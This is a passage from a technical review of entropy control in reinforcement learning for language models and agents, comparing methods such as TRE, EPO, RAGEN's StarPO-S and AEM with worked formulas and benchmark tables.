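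The pattern fits the leakage argument, but the effect at ordinary settings is too small to suggest a leak of 0.1% per token. With α = 0.001 and the longest limits, the bonus lowered the smaller model's score by 0.4 points on MATH and 0.9 on Countdown, and it slightly raised a 7-billion-parameter model's scores on both. A leak of 0.1% would put a ruinous token in about four in ten responses of 512 tokens, and Countdown accuracy would have dropped much further.

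### Bonuses for likely tokens only

AEnt and TRE keep the bonus but calculate it over fewer tokens. Each takes the most likely tokens at a position, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and rewards the entropy of the resulting distribution. This encourages the model to choose more evenly among plausible tokens without making implausible ones more likely.

AEnt leaves a fixed share of the vocabulary, such as the least likely third, out of the entropy calculation. It also adjusts α during training. In one set-up, α rises when the entropy over the remaining tokens is below 0.15, falls when it is above 0.24, and otherwise stays the same. Soft actor-critic instead adjusts α to move entropy towards a single target.

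AEnt has the highest average for all three models in the table above. With the first model, it kept entropy stable and went on improving after the other two methods had levelled off. It reached GRPO's best score in 35 GPU-hours, compared with 57 for GRPO itself and 49 for the plain bonus. The reason for the gain is less clear. The bound does not explain it, because removing a third of 150,000 tokens lowers Shen's bias term only from 11.9 to 11.5. Adjusting α does not explain it either, because a constant α gave similar scores in a separate test. In that test, however, entropy rose sharply midway through training, and the responses became longer and more repetitive.

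TRE (trust region entropy) restricts the bonus much more, applying it only over a "trust region" of tokens that are plausible under the model. In TRE-K, this region is the two most likely tokens. In TRE-P, it is the smallest set with a combined probability of at least 99%. If a single token has more than 99%, the set contains only that token and there is no bonus, so the model can remain certain where certainty is justified. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

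| Method | MATH, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B | MATH, 7B | Countdown, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 57.0 | 64.1 | 73.5 | 72.4 |
| Plain bonus | 56.6 | 63.2 | 73.7 | 72.6 |
| KL-Cov | 58.2 | 66.5 | 73.8 | 73.4 |
| TRE-K | 58.3 | 66.3 | 74.3 | 74.8 |
| TRE-P | 58.3 | 67.0 | 74.3 | 75.3 |

Accuracy fell when Huang and colleagues included more tokens in the set. On Countdown, the smaller model scored 66.3% with the two most likely tokens and 65.0% with the top ten. Raising the TRE-P threshold from 99% to 99.9% lowered its score from 67.0% to 65.7%. These results support the claim that unlikely tokens cause the problem.

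However, the comparison with the plain bonus isn't quite like for like. TRE multiplies its bonus by log V/log K, where V is the vocabulary size and K is the number of tokens in the set, to match the scale of entropy over the whole vocabulary. For two tokens the factor is about 17, so TRE-K pushes much harder towards equal probabilities than a plain bonus with the same α. This may be why TRE-K was unstable on Countdown. Midway through training, the average probability of the model's most likely token dropped to about 0.67, while under PPO it was close to 0.99.

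A restricted bonus also does not encourage exploration outside the set. If a proof needs a step that starts with a token to which the model assigns almost no probability, neither version of TRE will make the model more likely to try it. A KL penalty towards a reference policy has a similar limitation.

### Entropy in the advantage

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, use entropy to decide which tokens deserve more credit. They found that entropy was higher at words that direct an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however", and in sentences where the model checks its own work. Their method replaces each token's advantage A with

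A + min(wH, |A|/2),

where H is the entropy at that token's position and w is a weight, set to 0.4 for GRPO.

Suppose a successful attempt has an advantage of 1. A token chosen at an entropy of 0.1 nats gets 1.04, and one chosen at 1.5 nats gets 1.5, because the cap limits the bonus to half the size of the advantage. In a failed attempt with an advantage of −1, the same two tokens get −0.96 and −0.5. The method therefore reinforces uncertain choices more strongly in successful attempts and penalises them less in failed ones.

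This method is not an entropy bonus, because the algorithm treats H as a fixed number and the update has no term for raising it. Reinforcing a choice also increases the probability the model gives it, which reduces the extra credit next time. After 2,000 steps, entropy was 0.17 with this method and 0.34 with ordinary GRPO, both using clip-higher. A plain entropy bonus raised entropy but led to a sudden spike after step 1,500.

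On four benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 33.4% with GRPO, 34.3% with a plain entropy bonus added and 35.2% with the changed advantage. On AIME 2024, however, the plain bonus did better, with 16.0% to 12.6%. With PPO, the changed advantage raised the average from 33.0% to 36.4%. Responses became longer without becoming more repetitive, and Cheng and colleagues interpret the longer chains of reasoning as a sign of exploration.

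Pass@K counts the problems that a model solves at least once in K attempts. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the untrained model solved 20 at least once in 256 attempts, the GRPO model 14, and the model with the changed advantage 17. Training had made the model more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it could solve, and the new method recovered half of the loss. On AIME 2025, the three models solved 15, 15 and 16 problems, respectively.

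### How clipping changes entropy

The clipping limits in PPO and GRPO are usually 0.8 and 1.2 times a token's old probability. The upper limit mostly affects rare tokens. If a token with a probability of 0.01 leads to a good result, the objective stops rewarding increases once the probability reaches 0.012. A token at 0.9 never reaches its upper limit, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. The upper limit therefore lowers entropy by restricting how much unlikely but successful tokens can gain in probability.

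The lower limit stops the objective from reducing a token's probability further once it has fallen by a fifth, which protects rare tokens that appeared in failed attempts. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, isolate the effects of both limits by analysing training with random rewards. Random rewards give the model nothing to learn, and without clipping, entropy would stay the same on average for small updates. They prove that the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit reduces it. The result holds for policies that concentrate most of their probability on a few tokens, as pretrained language models do, but not for every policy.

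In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that entropy moved in the same directions in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. With the standard limits, entropy was 0.018. Raising the upper limit to 1.28 increased it to 0.54. Tightening the lower limit to 0.88 increased it to 0.047, and loosening it to 0.72 reduced it to 0.016. Removing both limits gave an entropy of 0.067, with almost the same accuracy as standard GRPO.

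A designer can therefore change entropy a great deal without an entropy term in the objective, which also complicates comparisons between papers. Cheng and colleagues used clip-higher in their baseline, and when they removed it, entropy fell from 0.34 to 0.03.

Jin and colleagues trace most of the collapse in entropy to tokens with positive advantages. The model mostly samples tokens that are already likely, so rewarding the tokens in a successful attempt usually makes likely tokens even more likely. Penalising the tokens in a failed attempt has the opposite effect. Entropy fell to 0.015 when they trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or more, but was 0.88 when they trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or less. This is compatible with the covariance formula, since a likely token with a positive advantage is the typical case of positive covariance. It also suggests a remedy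 that needs less computation. Removing a small random selection of positive-advantage tokens from the update gave an average accuracy of 44.9%, compared with 45.0% for Clip-Cov.

### Whether more entropy means better reasoning

Under Cui and colleagues' law, accuracy can rise only as entropy falls. Jin and colleagues tested this with a bonus whose α increased whenever entropy fell below 0.366, its level before training. Entropy dipped at first, then fluctuated around that level, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended higher than with ordinary GRPO. Cui and colleagues specified that their law describes training without intervention, so its ceiling on accuracy is not a limit on what the model can learn.

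Jin and colleagues also compared several of the remedies on the same model. The table gives average results on five mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy is the average over 64 attempts per problem, and pass@64 is the share of problems solved at least once.

| Method | Entropy | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
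| Clip-higher | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Bonus with adjusted α | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 |
| Entropy in the advantage | 0.017 | 45.5 | 71.0 |
| Less weight on positive advantages | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 |

The method with the lowest entropy has the second-best accuracy, and KL-Cov, the best method in Cui and colleagues' experiments, has the lowest accuracy. All the accuracies are within about two points of each other. Pass@64 follows entropy more closely, and the two methods with entropy below 0.02 have the lowest scores. Preserving entropy therefore improved the range of problems the model could solve more than its accuracy on an average attempt. Even so, plain GRPO with fewer updates per batch matched or beat most of the special methods on pass@64.

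Across seven benchmarks, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy during training ranged from −0.89 on a programming test to 0.63 on an instruction-following test, and was close to zero on MATH-500. Entropy benefited calibration more consistently than accuracy. GRPO made the model more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones, and a positive entropy bonus reduced this effect.

Researchers had not settled the matter by late 2026. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) still treats collapse as a problem that needs a better remedy, after earlier attempts with bonuses, KL penalties, altered clipping, training on selected tokens, and rebalancing of successes and failures. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, November 2026) compares six training objectives on Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters.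 The objectives' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy for the smaller model (27.8%) and one of the lowest entropies. KL-Cov had the best average accuracy for the larger model (35.7%). With a third objective, GTPO, entropy fell close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the larger model still solved 71% of MATH-500.

They trained each combination only once and updated only a small set of added weights, so the exact rankings may not hold elsewhere. In one run with Clip-Cov, the larger model's MATH-500 accuracy dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and only 1% still contained an answer in the required format. Because nearly every attempt failed, GRPO had no differences to learn from, and Clip-Cov provided almost no signal that could have helped the model recover.

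Yu and colleagues argue that the total entropy of a model's responses combines quantities that should be kept apart. For a task with right and wrong answers, it splits exactly into three parts:

H(Y) = H(R) + p₊ H(Y | correct) + p₋ H(Y | wrong).

Suppose a model is right half the time, with its correct responses split evenly between two solutions and its wrong responses split evenly among eight others. The entropy over whole responses is 2.08 nats. If training eliminates the wrong responses and keeps both solutions equally likely, entropy falls to 0.69 nats, but nothing useful is lost. If training also eliminates one of the solutions, entropy falls to zero.

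The same problem affects entropy over tokens, which most researchers track. In all 12 final models, it was higher in failed responses than in successful ones, so a high average can mean that a model is still making many uncertain mistakes. The results supported the covariance formula more strongly than the link to accuracy. Excluding the failed run, the formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between checkpoints in 95.5% of cases.

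To measure useful variety directly, Yu and colleagues grouped correct solutions by strategy and calculated an effective number of strategies, exp(H), where H is the entropy over strategies. This number is 2 when a model uses two strategies equally often and falls to 1.4 when it uses one of them 90% of the time. Every trained model they could assess had fewer effective strategies than the model it started from. Trained models that kept more effective strategies tended to solve more problems with 64 attempts at each, though Yu and colleagues describe this link as exploratory.

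## EPO: controlling entropy over many turns

In training for mathematical reasoning, researchers mostly worry that entropy will fall too far. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EPO* that for agents with many turns, the problem is instead that entropy swings up and down. Their method, Entropy-regularized Policy Optimization (EPO), adds an entropy bonus to PPO or GRPO and a penalty meant to damp the swings. They released the first version in 2025 and revised it in February 2026.

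### The diagnosis

The agents act in ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, where an episode can last 30 turns or more. They receive an undiscounted reward of 1 or 0 only at the end. The same weights generate every turn, so an update that makes the model more random on turn 1 can also make it more random on turn 30. An agent looking for an egg benefits from randomness when it chooses between the fridge and the countertop, but not once the egg is in the microwave.

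Xu and colleagues call the result an "exploration-exploitation cascade failure". They say that uncertainty from early turns carries over into later ones, and that the single reward cannot correct it at either stage. In the PPO run they plot, entropy fluctuated widely and reward hardly rose. With EPO, entropy fell steadily from 1.2 to 0.3 nats per token while reward increased.

Xu and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, giving early turns a larger entropy bonus than late ones. The entropy curves for early and late steps stayed almost the same as with equal bonuses. They conclude that the turns can't be controlled separately because they share the same model weights.

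The test only weakly supports that conclusion. "Early" and "late" refer to the first ten and last ten tokens of an episode, a tiny part of it when each response can have 512 tokens. The last ten are probably mostly the final command and its closing tag. The detailed account of the experiment also describes a different treatment, in which the bonus shrinks over training instead of from turn to turn. It reports that entropy did fall late in training.

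If the curves did not change, the bonus may just have been too weak. EPO sets α to 0.001, and Cui and colleagues found that a bonus with this weight hardly affected entropy in mathematical reasoning. Repeating the test with much larger weights would help show whether the bonus was too weak or the turns cannot be separated.

The model can also have different entropy at different turns even though the turns share weights, because the prompt includes the step number and recent history, which distinguish early turns from late ones. Eysenbach and Levine's navigation policy, for example, varied its entropy along the route. Sharing weights does make it harder to learn to control entropy separately at each turn.

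### The bonus and the band

EPO maximises

J = J₀ + α(H − βS),

where J₀ is the PPO or GRPO objective, H is the average entropy over tokens, S is the average penalty, and β is a weight that changes during training. This is the simpler kind of entropy bonus, without future entropy.

To calculate H, the algorithm averages entropy over the tokens in each turn, then over the turns in each attempt, then over the attempts in the batch. Turns in the same attempt therefore count equally, however long they are. If one turn has 20 tokens at 1.0 nat and another has 180 tokens at 0.2 nats, H is 0.6, whereas an average over all 200 tokens would be 0.28.

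The penalty compares each token's entropy h with M, the mean of the average entropies from all previous updates:

penalty = w[max(0, κ₁M − h) + max(0, h − κ₂M)].

The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set the edges of a band around the historical average, and w sets the size of the penalty. In both environments, Xu and colleagues set κ₁ to 0 and κ₂ to 2, so the lower edge is zero. A token's entropy is never negative, so it cannot fall below that edge. Even a complete collapse in entropy would therefore bring no penalty, and only the ordinary bonus protects against it.

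For example, in the run where entropy fell from 1.2 to 0.3 nats, M would be 0.75 by the end if the fall was steady, and the band would run from 0 to 1.5 nats. A token at 0.2 nats is inside the band and has no penalty. A token at 2.0 nats is 0.5 nats above the band, and w appears to be 0.05 for ScienceWorld, so the token's penalty is 0.025. β is about 1 by then, so after multiplication by α, the penalty subtracts 0.000025 at that token, while the bonus adds 0.002.

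One more nat of entropy at the same token would add 0.001 in bonus and subtract only 0.00005 in penalty, so the objective still rewards the model for becoming more random outside the band. With these settings, the penalty cancels at most 10% of the bonus in ScienceWorld and, with w at 0.1, at most 20% in ALFWorld.

The band can also penalize tokens when average entropy is steady. Suppose that in every update 80% of tokens have an entropy of 0.05 nats and the other 20% have 2.3 nats. The average stays at 0.5 nats, but the upper edge of the band is 1.0, so a fifth of all tokens are penalized. Cheng and colleagues found that high-entropy tokens in mathematical reasoning often determine the direction of the argument, so the penalty may fall mainly on points where the model makes a real choice.

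The schedule for the penalty is

β = 1 + exp(−3k/m),

where k is the number of the current update and m is half the total. β starts at 2, falls to 1.05 halfway through and ends close to 1. Xu and colleagues call this weighting adaptive, but it depends only on the update number and does not react to the entropy that the algorithm measures. Their abstract describes a transition to strong stabilisation, while the formula makes the penalty strongest at the start.

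An appendix defines the penalty as a fixed value w for any token whose entropy is outside the band. This version would have no effect on gradient-based training, because a tiny change in a token's entropy almost never changes the penalty. The appendix uses it to add a correction to Shen's bound on how far a trained policy falls short of the best one. With the ScienceWorld settings, the correction is at most 0.001 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.0001, compared with a bias term of 11.9 for a 1,000-token response. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect a large improvement.

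### Results on ScienceWorld and ALFWorld

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 120 updates on ScienceWorld and Qwen2.5-3B for 150 updates on ALFWorld. They ran each method three times. The table gives success rates in per cent on tasks like those in training ("familiar") and on tasks that differ from them ("new").

| Environment and method | Familiar, peak | Familiar, average | New, peak | New, average |
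|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, PPO | 64.6 | 38.4 | 58.3 | 39.1 |
| ScienceWorld, PPO with EPO | 100.0 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 96.2 |
| ScienceWorld, GRPO | 93.8 | 81.6 | 91.7 | 80.9 |
| ScienceWorld, GRPO with EPO | 95.8 | 83.8 | 95.8 | 81.3 |
| ALFWorld, PPO | 95.8 | 72.3 | 87.5 | 70.9 |
| ALFWorld, PPO with EPO | 85.4 | 73.4 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| ALFWorld, GRPO | 87.5 | 63.3 | 83.3 | 63.5 |
| ALFWorld, GRPO with EPO | 91.7 | 75.8 | 89.6 | 75.4 |

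The headline gain of 152% is the relative increase from 38.4% to 96.8%, or 58.4 percentage points. EPO added only 2.2 points to GRPO in the same environment. On ALFWorld, it raised the average on familiar tasks by 12.5 points for GRPO and 1.1 points for PPO.

The peak is each run's best test result, averaged over the three runs. With a test every five updates, each run has at least 24 chances to get a lucky result. Every peak in the table is a multiple of 1/48, which suggests that each test used only 16 tasks per run. An agent with a steady success rate of 75% would solve at least 15 of 16 tasks in about 6% of tests, and would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 15 tests. PPO's drop from 95.8% to 85.4% on ALFWorld would be a difference of five tasks out of 48, and the averages for the same runs hardly differ.

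The average column is more reliable, but its definition differs between environments. On ALFWorld, it covers every test from update 125 onwards. On ScienceWorld, Xu and colleagues judged separately for each run when performance had settled. They averaged PPO from update 100 or 105 to 120, and PPO with EPO from update 60 or 70 to 120. This choice cannot explain a 58-point gap, because the later start gives plain PPO more time to improve.

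The choice of which updates to average could account for the small gain with GRPO. The averages for the three runs of GRPO with EPO cover updates 60 to 80, 80 to 120 and 25 to 120, so the first leaves out the last 40 updates. All three averages for plain GRPO run to the end of training. The 2.2-point difference between these averages is therefore weak evidence that EPO improves final success.

EPO may have a clearer advantage in learning speed. On ScienceWorld, GRPO with EPO passed 80% success within 40 updates, when plain GRPO was still struggling to exceed 60%.

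The paper's table also includes results that Xu and colleagues took from another publication. Among these, the GRPO variant by Feng and colleagues scores 53.4% on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, far below the 81.6% average that Xu and colleagues obtained with plain GRPO. Feng and colleagues designed their method to improve on GRPO, so differences in set-up may explain much of the gap. Only the comparisons with PPO and GRPO isolate the effect of EPO.

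### How much comes from rescuing PPO

The same 7-billion-parameter model learned ScienceWorld well with plain GRPO, without EPO. Of the 58.4 points that PPO gained from EPO, the first 43.2 brought it up to plain GRPO's level, and the other 15.2 took it beyond. By this measure, about three-quarters of the gain came from repairing a weak baseline. The remaining quarter is still substantial, and PPO with EPO had the best average on ScienceWorld.

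Xu and colleagues also trained agents with the entropy bonus but without the band penalty. The values below, except the averages for the plain algorithms, are approximate levels from smoothed training curves.

| ScienceWorld | No bonus | Bonus only | Bonus and band |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 38% | 50–60% | 80–100% |
| GRPO | 82% | 60% | 70–85% |

The bonus and the penalty both seem to help PPO. With GRPO, the bonus alone seems to have lowered success by about 20 points, and adding the penalty recovered most or all of those points. GRPO's improvement from "bonus only" to "bonus and band" therefore doesn't show that the penalty is essential, since the penalty mainly undid the harm from the bonus.

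These differences are puzzling because the penalty is so small. It cancels at most 10% of the bonus on some tokens, yet runs with it reached 80% or more, while runs without it levelled off at 50–60%. If the penalty helps by weakening the bonus, lowering α from 0.001 to 0.0009 for every token should help at least as much, and would be a simple control. PPO was also unstable here, so three runs may differ a lot by chance.

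On ALFWorld, PPO reached about 80% success with or without the penalty, but it got there roughly 20 updates sooner with the penalty. Holding β constant slowed early progress, but final success was about the same, at 70–80%. Xu and colleagues attribute the different results on ScienceWorld to its sparser feedback, although they describe both environments as giving a reward only at the end.

On ScienceWorld, EPO also outperformed the method of Cheng and colleagues, which raises the advantage of tokens the model is uncertain about. EPO approached 100%, while PPO with their method levelled off at 50–60%, about the same as with a plain entropy bonus. Reducing the bonus during training did worse than keeping it constant.

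### The echo trap

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, give another explanation of why training over many turns fails. They trained Qwen2.5 models with PPO and GRPO on four tasks: a bandit, Sokoban, WebShop and Frozen Lake, a grid game in which the agent often slips sideways on the ice. The models had half a billion parameters, except for WebShop, where they had three billion. On most tasks, performance improved at first and later collapsed.

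In the bandit, the model chooses between arms called Phoenix, which always gives a reward of 0.15, and Dragon, which gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time. Before training, the model wrote varied guesses about what the names might imply. After 150 updates, it wrote nearly the same sentence every time, saying it would pick Dragon, and then picked it. Wang and colleagues call this the "echo trap". Training rewards wording that happened to accompany success, the model repeats it, and its new attempts add more examples of the same wording.

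Dragon is the better arm on average, so a model that has learned this can reasonably keep choosing it. Training suffers when the model stops producing attempts that would show it how to improve, or when later updates destroy what it has learned.

A drop in the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task was an early warning of collapse. With PPO on Frozen Lake, the spread dropped sharply at update 40, while average reward collapsed only at update 90. Training rarely recovered after the later, sudden jumps in the size of the gradient. Entropy declined steadily in healthy runs, but in the failed GRPO runs on the bandit and Sokoban it rose rapidly or moved erratically. Swings in entropy therefore appear in this account too, as a symptom of collapse.

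A narrow spread of rewards may be dangerous because GRPO divides by their standard deviation when it calculates advantages. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts earn 1.0 and the other earns 0.9 because of a formatting error. The odd attempt's advantage is −3.87, the same as if it had failed completely and earned zero, so trivial differences get as much weight as real ones did once the real ones disappear.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, StarPO-S, ranks tasks by the spread of their rewards and trains only on the top quarter. It also removes the KL penalty and raises the upper clipping limit. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping three-quarters of the tasks extended stable training from 100 to 140 updates, and keeping half prevented collapse. GRPO benefited less.

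Stable training did not make these small models good at the tasks. One model solved 20.3% of Sokoban puzzles after training with StarPO-S, and 74.6% after imitating solutions from a search program. The model's reasoning also shrank from 307 tokens at the start of Sokoban training to about 90 after 200 updates. Removing the reasoning hardly changed its success on Sokoban. When the reward depends only on the outcome, training does little to preserve reasoning that does not affect the outcome.

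### Telling the two accounts apart

The bandit task is the strongest evidence against shared weights across turns as a general explanation for collapse. Training collapsed there even though the task has only one turn, so early uncertainty had no later turn to affect. Training on WebShop, which has many turns, did not collapse, and the spread of rewards stayed high. The WebShop comparison is less controlled because Wang and colleagues used a larger model and stopped after 100 updates instead of 200.

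RAGEN also used an entropy bonus with α = 0.001, as in EPO. The bonus did not prevent the echo trap, which agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that a plain bonus is not enough. But the two failures may differ, because Xu and colleagues' PPO agent never improved much, whereas the agents in RAGEN learned something and then lost it.

Giving early and late turns separate trainable weights would test the cascade explanation. If sharing weights causes the instability, a larger entropy bonus on early turns should then raise entropy only on those turns, and training should become more stable. If the echo trap is the cause, the model should still settle into repeated phrases.

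The order of events would also help distinguish the echo trap from the cascade explanation. In an echo trap, the spread of rewards should narrow before entropy becomes erratic. If entropy starts to swing while attempts at the same task still earn very different rewards, the cascade explanation is more plausible. Researchers could also swap the remedies by filtering tasks on ScienceWorld without an entropy bonus and adding EPO's band penalty to the bandit.

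Average entropy can also miss another kind of repetition. *RAGEN-2* (2026) separates how varied a model's reasoning is for one input from how much that reasoning depends on the input, which it measures as mutual information. Suppose an agent chooses evenly among the same four stock paragraphs in every kitchen. Its entropy over paragraphs is log 4, or 1.39 nats, but the mutual information is zero because its choice doesn't depend on the kitchen. A second agent that always uses a different one of the four paragraphs for each of four equally common kitchens has zero entropy within each kitchen and mutual information of 1.39 nats. An entropy bonus favours the first agent, although only the second responds to its surroundings.

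A third possible cause of instability, which doesn't require shared turns or repeated phrases, is the size of the updates from uncertain choices. Wang, Liu and colleagues point out in *Harnessing Uncertainty* that these updates are larger than those from confident choices. When a model samples a token, the update to that token's logit is proportional to one minus its probability. The factor is 0.5 for a token with a probability of 0.5, which is 50 times the factor of 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99. In a long episode with one final reward, an uncertain step that had nothing to do with the outcome can receive a large update in the wrong direction. Scaling each step's update to offset this effect, while leaving the entropy bonus unchanged, would show how much of the instability it causes.

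## AEM and the choice of what to vary: tokens, responses, actions or prompts

The entropy bonus in EPO rewards variety in tokens, as do most of the bonuses for mathematical reasoning. But an agent's environment responds only to the command it receives, and one command can have many wordings. Suppose an agent writes "go to the fridge", "walk to the fridge", "head to the fridge" or "move to the fridge" with equal probability, and the program that reads its output maps all four to the same command. The entropy over texts is log 4, or 1.39 nats, while the entropy over executed actions is zero.

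### Bonuses that pay for paraphrase

Every text leads to exactly one action, so the entropy over texts splits into two parts:

H(text) = H(action) + H(text | action).

The last term is the average entropy of the wording once the action is known. If the agent chooses evenly between the fridge and the countertop, with four equally likely wordings for each, the entropy over texts is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08 nats.

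A bonus on the text rewards variety in wording and variety in action equally. Changing the wording doesn't reduce the task reward, but changing the action often does, so paraphrasing is the easiest way to earn the bonus. The bonus can also distort the choice of action. Suppose two places are equally good to search, but the agent has four wordings for going to the fridge and one for going to the countertop. The soft policy over texts gives all five wordings the same probability, so the agent goes to the fridge 80% of the time.

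In ALFWorld, most of the room for variety is in the reasoning before the command. With about 35 valid commands, the entropy over actions is at most log 35, or about 3.6 nats, whereas 200 tokens of reasoning at 0.3 nats each add up to 60 nats. The average entropy per token is therefore a poor measure of how varied the agent's actions are.

*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) measures entropy at four levels: the raw text of the action, a standardised command, groups of similar texts, and broad families of action. The planned check required gaps of no more than 0.15 across the levels. The results failed this check, so the study does not treat its random comparison runs as matched in entropy.

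More entropy over tokens does not reliably mean better results. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compares agents that work in a computer terminal, and the one with the highest entropy after training did not solve the most tasks within 16 attempts. In *RAGEN-2*, the entropy of the reasoning correlated slightly negatively with final performance (−0.11 to −0.14), while a measure of how much the reasoning depended on the input had a correlation of +0.39.

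*RAGEN-2* also separates the task-reward gradient from the combined gradient of the KL penalty and entropy bonus. On tasks where all attempts earned similar rewards, the reward gradient shrank but the combined gradient stayed about the same. The bonus therefore has the most influence on those tasks.

### How one response changes entropy

Adaptive Entropy Modulation (*AEM*; Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole response, with both its reasoning and its command, as a single unit because the environment reacts only once the response is complete.

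The surprise of a response is −log p, where p is the probability of the whole response, and the response entropy H is the average surprise. Zhao and colleagues prove that training on one sampled response changes entropy at a rate of

A × (surprise − H),

where A is the response's advantage. Suppose the model has three possible responses with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.80 nats. The table shows the effect of training on each one with an advantage of +1 or −1.

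| Probability | Surprise | Effect if rewarded | Effect if punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.36 | −0.45 | +0.45 |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | +0.81 | −0.81 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | +1.50 | −1.50 |

Rewarding the most common response lowers entropy, and punishing it raises entropy. The effects are reversed for the two rarer responses. The change in entropy is the rate in the table multiplied by the step size. With a step size of 0.01, rewarding the most common response changes the probabilities to 0.703, 0.198 and 0.099, and entropy falls from 0.802 to 0.797.

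Averaging this result over the policy's own responses gives the covariance formula that Cui and colleagues used for tokens. Both describe an idealised update. The result also assumes that the update doesn't change which situations the agent visits, although in practice an agent that acts differently reaches different situations.

Zhao and colleagues extend the result to objectives with an entropy bonus. The bonus adds α times the variance of the surprise, whichever response the model sampled. In the example, the variance is 0.49, so a bonus with α = 0.001 adds about 0.0005. A single response with an advantage of 1 has an effect roughly a thousand times as large, although the effects of different responses partly cancel. This helps explain why weak bonuses often made no visible difference to entropy.

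### From exploration to exploitation

AEM has no entropy bonus. It multiplies each response's advantage by a number that depends on how uncertain the model was when it wrote that response. The exact response entropy would require a sum over every possible text, so the algorithm uses an approximation:

1. It averages the entropy of the tokens in each response.
2. It takes all the responses from all attempts at the same task and rescales these averages, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
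3. For a rescaled value h, it calculates exp(−h) and divides by the mean of exp(−h) over the group.

Three responses with rescaled values of 0, 0.5 and 1 get multipliers of 1.52, 0.92 and 0.56. If the highest and lowest averages differ by less than 0.1 nats, every multiplier is 1.

Confident responses therefore get larger updates, and uncertain ones get smaller updates. Suppose the most common response in the table has a multiplier of 1.52 and the rarest has 0.56. If the attempt failed, penalizing the most common response now raises entropy by 0.68 instead of 0.45, and penalizing the rarest lowers it by 0.84 instead of 1.50. Both changes leave entropy higher than it would be without the multipliers. After a success the signs are reversed, so the multipliers leave entropy lower.

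Zhao and colleagues conclude that AEM preserves exploration early in training, when most attempts fail, and shifts towards exploitation as successes accumulate. This explanation is incomplete for GRPO, where the advantages in a group sum to zero, so two successes have the same total weight as six failures. Failed attempts often run longer and so contain more responses, which may push entropy up at first.

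The entropy curves show the predicted pattern. On WebShop, entropy under plain GRPO collapsed at the start and then stayed flat. With AEM, it began higher and ended lower.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the approximation by sampling 64 responses in each of 64 situations to estimate the true response entropy. The multiplier was on the correct side of 1 in 55 situations (86%). In another test, they left out the responses that should lower entropy according to the formula, and entropy rose over the first 50 training steps. When they left out the others, it fell.

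### What AEM gained

The table shows the success rates, in per cent, of Qwen2.5 models before and after adding AEM to three training methods. One of these, GSPO, is related to GRPO but already works with whole responses.

| Base method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.0 → 76.8 | 65.0 → 70.6 | 78.7 → 84.4 | 75.9 → 80.5 |
| GSPO | 66.7 → 71.9 | 61.5 → 66.9 | 80.7 → 83.4 | 71.6 → 72.1 |
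| DAPO | 88.5 → 94.5 | 75.9 → 78.5 | 96.1 → 96.6 | 86.7 → 88.9 |

All 12 averages improved, and AEM's calculations took about 1% of the training time. Some of the gains are within the variation between runs. With GSPO and the smaller model on ALFWorld, for example, the gain is 5.2 points and the standard deviations are 5.3 and 8.4.

The gain was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that an agent solves by editing code. Zhao and colleagues added AEM to DeepSWE, an open training recipe for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The share of problems solved rose 1.4 points, from 42.3% to 43.7%, or about seven more problems. The averages varied by 0.3 to 0.4 points between runs, so the gain is probably real.

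A further test on WebShop shows that each multiplier must be applied to its own response. When the researchers shuffled the multipliers within each group, the success rate was 64.8%, about the same as plain GRPO's 65.0%. When they reversed the rule, so that uncertain responses got larger updates, the success rate was 64.5%, and the average shopping score fell from 83.6 to 77.2.

These experiments support using a response's own uncertainty to set the size of its update. They don't show that the response is a better unit than the action, because reasoning usually makes up most of a response and so determines most of its average entropy. Two responses that reason differently but end in the same command count as different. Comparing AEM with a version that measured uncertainty only over the command would test which unit works better.

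### The same multiplier with another purpose

Wang and colleagues had already used almost the same multiplier in *Harnessing Uncertainty* to offset the large updates from uncertain choices. Their method, Entropy-Modulated Policy Gradients (EMPG), also averages token entropy over one cycle of reasoning and acting, and gives confident steps larger updates. EMPG compares each step with all the others in the training batch, whereas AEM compares each step only with others from the same task.

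EMPG also adds a "future clarity" bonus when the model is more certain at its next step. This reverses the incentive in soft actor-critic, which favours states where the agent will have more entropy. The bonus can encourage an agent to gather information. If opening a drawer reveals the egg, the next command is obvious, and the agent earns a bonus for opening the drawer. But an agent stuck repeating the same useless command is also very certain of its next step, so it can earn the bonus without having learned anything.

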